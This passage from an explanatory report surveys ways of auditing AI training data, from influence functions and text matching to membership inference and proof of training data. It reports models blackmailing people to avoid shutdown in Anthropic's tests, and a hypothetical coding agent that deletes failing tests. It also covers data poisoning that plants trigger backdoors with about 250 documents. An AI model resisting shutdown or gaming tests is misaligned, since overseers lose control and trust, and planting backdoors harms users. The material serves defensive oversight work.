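Checking a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. At that speed, 100 computers could check every repository on Hugging Face in about 40 days, although larger models would add to the time. It would therefore be practical for a platform to require the name of a model's parent and test whether it is plausible. The check would also help with synthetic data, because it can show whether a student and teacher share a base model, which is when subliminal learning is most likely.

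The tool wouldn't find Coder-3, however, because the tool compares parameters, and training on another model's answers (distillation) doesn't copy them. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that determined people can disguise a model's origins. Nobody outside a company can run the check on parameters the company keeps secret.

Only the consultancy could have recorded its use of Coder-3. A rule could require every firm that publishes a model to describe its own training step and attach the parent model's record, or the word "unknown" if there isn't one. This would be a small burden on each firm, but it would not recover history that earlier firms never wrote down. If the agent's ancestry includes an "unknown", the invoicing company could give the agent cloud keys with fewer permissions and check more of its work.

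## Tracing behaviour back to training data and checking a developer's record

Suppose the software-engineering agent's developer has kept complete records, and an investigator wants to know why the agent deletes failing tests. The register lists thousands of code projects, the migration exercises and billions of web pages, but it doesn't identify which of them led to the behaviour. The investigator also has to rely on the developer's claim that the register is accurate. Researchers have methods for both problems, but have mostly tested them on models far smaller than those a regulator would investigate.

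### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Doing that for every example would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ as

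$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on an example. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. Dividing that number by $n$, the number of training examples, gives the estimated rise in the loss on $z'$ if the developer had left out $z$. A positive result means that training on $z$ helped the model on $z'$.

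For example, a model with one parameter might predict that every database migration takes the same number of minutes. Its loss is half the squared error. It is trained on 100 migrations that took 5 minutes on average, so it predicts 5. One of those migrations took 9 minutes, and a new migration takes 6. The gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 for the training example and 5 − 6 = −1 for the new one, and the curvature is 1. The influence is therefore 4, and the estimated rise in loss on the new migration from removing the 9-minute one is 4/100, or 0.04. Retraining without the 9-minute migration lowers the prediction to 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.041, which is very close to the estimate.

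This doesn't work for a language model because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. Its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up around 60 petabytes, which is too large to invert in practice. Researchers use simplified versions instead. GradSim ignores the curvature, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. The formula also assumes that training ended where the loss was lowest, but developers usually stop before then.

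### How well the estimates hold up

Sindlinger and colleagues checked the simplified versions by retraining. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the training sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. They then focused on test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. A good method should rank those sentences as the most influential.

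The results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples came from the removed set. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, no method exceeded 35%.

Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could plausibly help a model learn to write that a boy hurt himself. An investigator using these methods would get reasonable leads, many of them indirect. The experiments also used small GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and a run of 33 trillion tokens uses almost 6,000 times as much data.

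A high score also doesn't guarantee that removing the data would change the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting data in language models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a test of whether training on data linked to a behaviour would produce it. The behaviour was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers selected documents that their method had linked to it, turned them into prompts and answers, and fine-tuned models on them. The models did not become coherently misaligned when the answers kept the original content, but they did when another model wrote new answers derived from the same documents. The original documents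 may have contributed to the behaviour, but they were not enough to produce it.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer under investigation could run several methods and report only the one that points to a supplier's dataset. A regulator should therefore name the method before anyone sees the results. Even then, it could use influence scores only for deciding which data to examine first, and would need a retraining experiment before blaming anyone.

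The evidence is weaker still for reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used it to strengthen a 1.5-billion-parameter model's planted habit of answering one made-up word with another. Some early attempts earned a bonus for doing so. An earlier, similar set-up showed that such boosted attempts were a real cause for tracing methods to find. Retraining without them made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random attempts changed nothing.

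The attribution methods picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance would, but a control that ranked steps only by gradient size, using no information about the habit, did about as well. Results for individual attempts changed between training runs, and even between fresh samples from the same model. One signal appeared in all three runs, in the gradients of the few tokens that made up the habit, and those gradients may be a better place to look.

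An investigator of the test-deleting agent would do better to find the stored attempts in which deleting a test earned full marks, then ask the developer to repeat that stage of training without them. This takes one extra run of a single stage and directly tests whether those attempts caused the behaviour.

### Matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words a model produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a name in a phone book, without scanning the whole collection. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves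 up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around four and a half seconds.

Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. If the agent writes a standard error message that appears in 10,000 code projects, the search might show ten of them, and removing those ten would probably change nothing. The agent could also have assembled the message from other material. The real cause may even share no words with the output, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed.

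Code is particularly hard to trace because programmers rename variables and functions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on snippets renamed in this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short phrases that many documents share.

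A regulator could rely on text matching today to check whether a given passage appears word for word in the training data. The developer would have to run the search or provide the data, since nobody else has a copy. Liu and colleagues kept their index on 40 terabytes of disks. At the same ratio, an index for 33 trillion tokens would need roughly 290 terabytes, which is manageable. But a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a paraphrase or a document the developer left out of the index.

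### Poisoned documents

Very small parts of a record can matter because of data poisoning. An attacker publishes documents, hoping that a developer will collect them and that a model trained on them will misbehave when given a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to plant a harmless behaviour: the model would produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not work. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest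 models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, copying customer records to a stranger's server, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a behaviour in a frontier model.

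If the number stayed near 250, though, sampling the data would be almost useless as a defence. A reviewer who checked 4,000 pages, the number China's standard requires, chosen at random from 33 billion web pages would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of seeing any of the 250.

A complete copy of the data would be much more useful after something had gone wrong. Once an investigator knew the trigger phrase, a text search could find every document containing it within seconds, and the stored addresses would show which sites the documents came from. The developer could then remove those documents and warn other developers who had collected the same pages.

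### Blackmail and science fiction

In tests published in 2025, Anthropic placed Claude and other companies' models in fictional workplaces, where they sometimes blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the popular version of the explanation, but the research behind it is more cautious.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour or had failed to cover such situations. They now think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. They argue that when it acted as an agent in a dramatic scenario, it fell back on expectations about how an AI would behave, which it had learned from its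 original training data, "most likely" from science fiction.

The researchers' evidence is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was tied to the Claude character. They also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behaved well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

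This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that stories caused it; exercise can lower blood pressure even when salt raised it. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, even though those conversations were not stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues remain unsure which features of the stories help. A stronger test, following the design of Sindlinger and colleagues, would train one model with fiction about AI and another without it, then compare how often each resorts to blackmail.

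The better-supported finding is that the safety training lacked examples of tool use. Attribution methods are badly suited to finding such a gap because they can only rank data that exists, but an assessor reading a good training record might have noticed it. A regulator who believed the headline might instead require developers to filter out novels about evil robots.

### Was this document in the training data?

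All of this assumes the record is accurate. An investigator can try to check part of it from the outside using membership inference, which means inferring from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. Models usually assign slightly higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the investigator can measure the probability the model assigns to the document.

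Some text is predictable whether or not the model was trained on it. A standard software licence will score highly even if the model never saw that copy, while an unusual poem may score poorly even if it was in the data. Seeing a document once among trillions of tokens has far less effect on its score than these differences do. Some early methods seemed to work because researchers had compared older documents from the training data with newer ones from outside it, which simple programs could tell apart without using the model. In fairer comparisons, most methods did little better than guessing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes research arguing that membership inference cannot reliably confirm or refute that a specific record was used.

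Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a much cleaner test. They repeated a late stage of training for a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, using 7,814 pairs of documents matched for type, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The model's original developer had already released a version trained on the same data without the inserted documents, so the researchers could use it as a reference. They scored each document by

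$$s(d)=\frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{model}}(d)-\log p_{\text{reference}}(d)\right]$$

where $d$ is the document, $T$ is its length in tokens, and each $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to its text. Subtracting the reference removes most of the effect of the document being easy or hard to predict.

Without a reference, the best method ranked a training document above an unseen one only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the reference, the figure rose to 77%, which is better but still not enough to judge a single document. When the researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, they caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. A regulator using that threshold on 100,000 documents, 200 of them from the training data, would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

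Allowing for noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the share caught to 31.4%. Repeating a paper in the data also helped. With eight copies, the researchers caught 79%, though they had only about 100 pairs to test this on.

Testing a whole collection at once gave the largest gain. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance, they needed 14 pairs when the reference model had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before that stage of training).

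For this to work, an investigator needs comparable documents that the model was not trained on. In the experiment, scientific papers that the model had never seen also became more predictable, because it had trained on similar ones. This shift was almost twice as large as the extra effect of training on a paper itself. Without these documents for comparison, an investigator could easily accuse a developer of using a collection when the developer had used only similar ones.

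Test designers could make contamination easier to detect by randomly withholding half of a safety test's questions from publication. If a later model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to the text of the published half, that would be good evidence that its training data included those questions. For a closed model, the developer would also have to provide the token probabilities and preferably a similar model for reference. With both, a regulator could treat the result for a collection of documents as supporting evidence. It should not rely on membership inference to decide whether a single document was used, and results from a one-billion-parameter model do not show how well the method works on a frontier model.

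### Re-running parts of the training

A developer could instead prove that its record is true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this proof of training data. It has three stages:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that fixes both the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single item changes both, so the developer can't work backwards later to find an innocent dataset that fits the same model.
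2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, a verifier chooses some segments, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has lied about 10 of them. Each random check has a 99% chance of choosing an honest segment, so the chance that 100 checks find at least one false segment is

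$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If the verifier never picks the same segment twice, the figure is 65%. Reaching 95% requires checking about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the training run. If only one segment is false, checking 100 segments has a 10% chance of finding it.

Re-running 100 of the 1,000 segments in a training run that cost $139 million would cost about $14 million. Choi and colleagues therefore add a cheaper test for every segment, based on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data that supposedly came just before it, the verifier has good reason to re-run that segment. Testing 1% of the data this way and checking the seed together add about 1.3% to the computing cost of training, or $1.8 million in this example.

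The repeated segment will not match exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic add up. The verifier has to accept a result that is close enough:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}<\varepsilon$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat W_i$ is the verifier's result. The numerator is the distance between $W_i$ and $\hat W_i$, and the denominator is the average distance the parameters moved during the segment. Honest developers will fail the check if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is too small, but a dishonest one can hide changes within it if it is too large. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing gradients instead and setting the tolerance from the variation measured in practice.

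### Data left out of the record

A false declaration of training data is hardest to catch when it leaves data out. The low-compute test can't detect undeclared data because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Re-running a segment of the training can detect it if the developer added enough. In an experiment with GPT-2, adding 5% of undeclared code to one segment left a visible difference. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, including those used to plant hidden behaviours. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is about a thousandth of 1% of a 33-billion-token segment in a 33-trillion-token run. The difference could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

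*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that checks individual updates, which are much smaller than segments. It keeps a signed record of every change to the model's parameters and reruns a random 1% of the updates during training. It can rerun them exactly because it saves the compiled program that carried them out. In tests, it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data, at amounts comparable to those in known poisoning attacks. Training took up to 19% longer, and the largest model tested had 2 billion parameters.

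Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training. If a developer put it all into 10 updates, checking 1% of updates would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. However, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned documents when they are packed densely into each update.

The system also depends on software that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it, which is a strong assumption when a company has skilled engineers and a reason to cheat. Hardware attestation could be more reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed processor in a tamper-proof case that would record training activity, including hashes of the data. Purely cryptographic proofs would require less trust, but according to OVIG's survey of the field, they take too much computation for routine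 training of large models. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update to a model with 500 billion parameters would take about 14 hours.

None of these proofs can establish where the data came from. A developer could prove that it trained on exactly the files in its register, even if the register gave the wrong source for half of them.

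Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap for high-autonomy AI. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover it, because the agent's attempts are generated during training and the developer can't commit to them in advance. The developer could commit to the exercises and scoring programs before training, and to each batch of attempts as the agent produces it. That would make later editing detectable, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had produced those attempts.

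A regulator could not rely on proof of training data for a frontier model today, since nobody has publicly demonstrated it at that scale. But the regulator could still require developers to prepare now, because they can't create the evidence afterwards. Developers would have to derive the random seed from the training data, record the order in which the data is used and keep the checkpoints. For a model with 500 billion parameters, a checkpoint with everything needed to restart training might be 6 terabytes. Storing 1,000 of them at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $120,000 a month, which is little compared with the cost of the run. To protect the files from theft, a verifier should probably work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and take away only the results.
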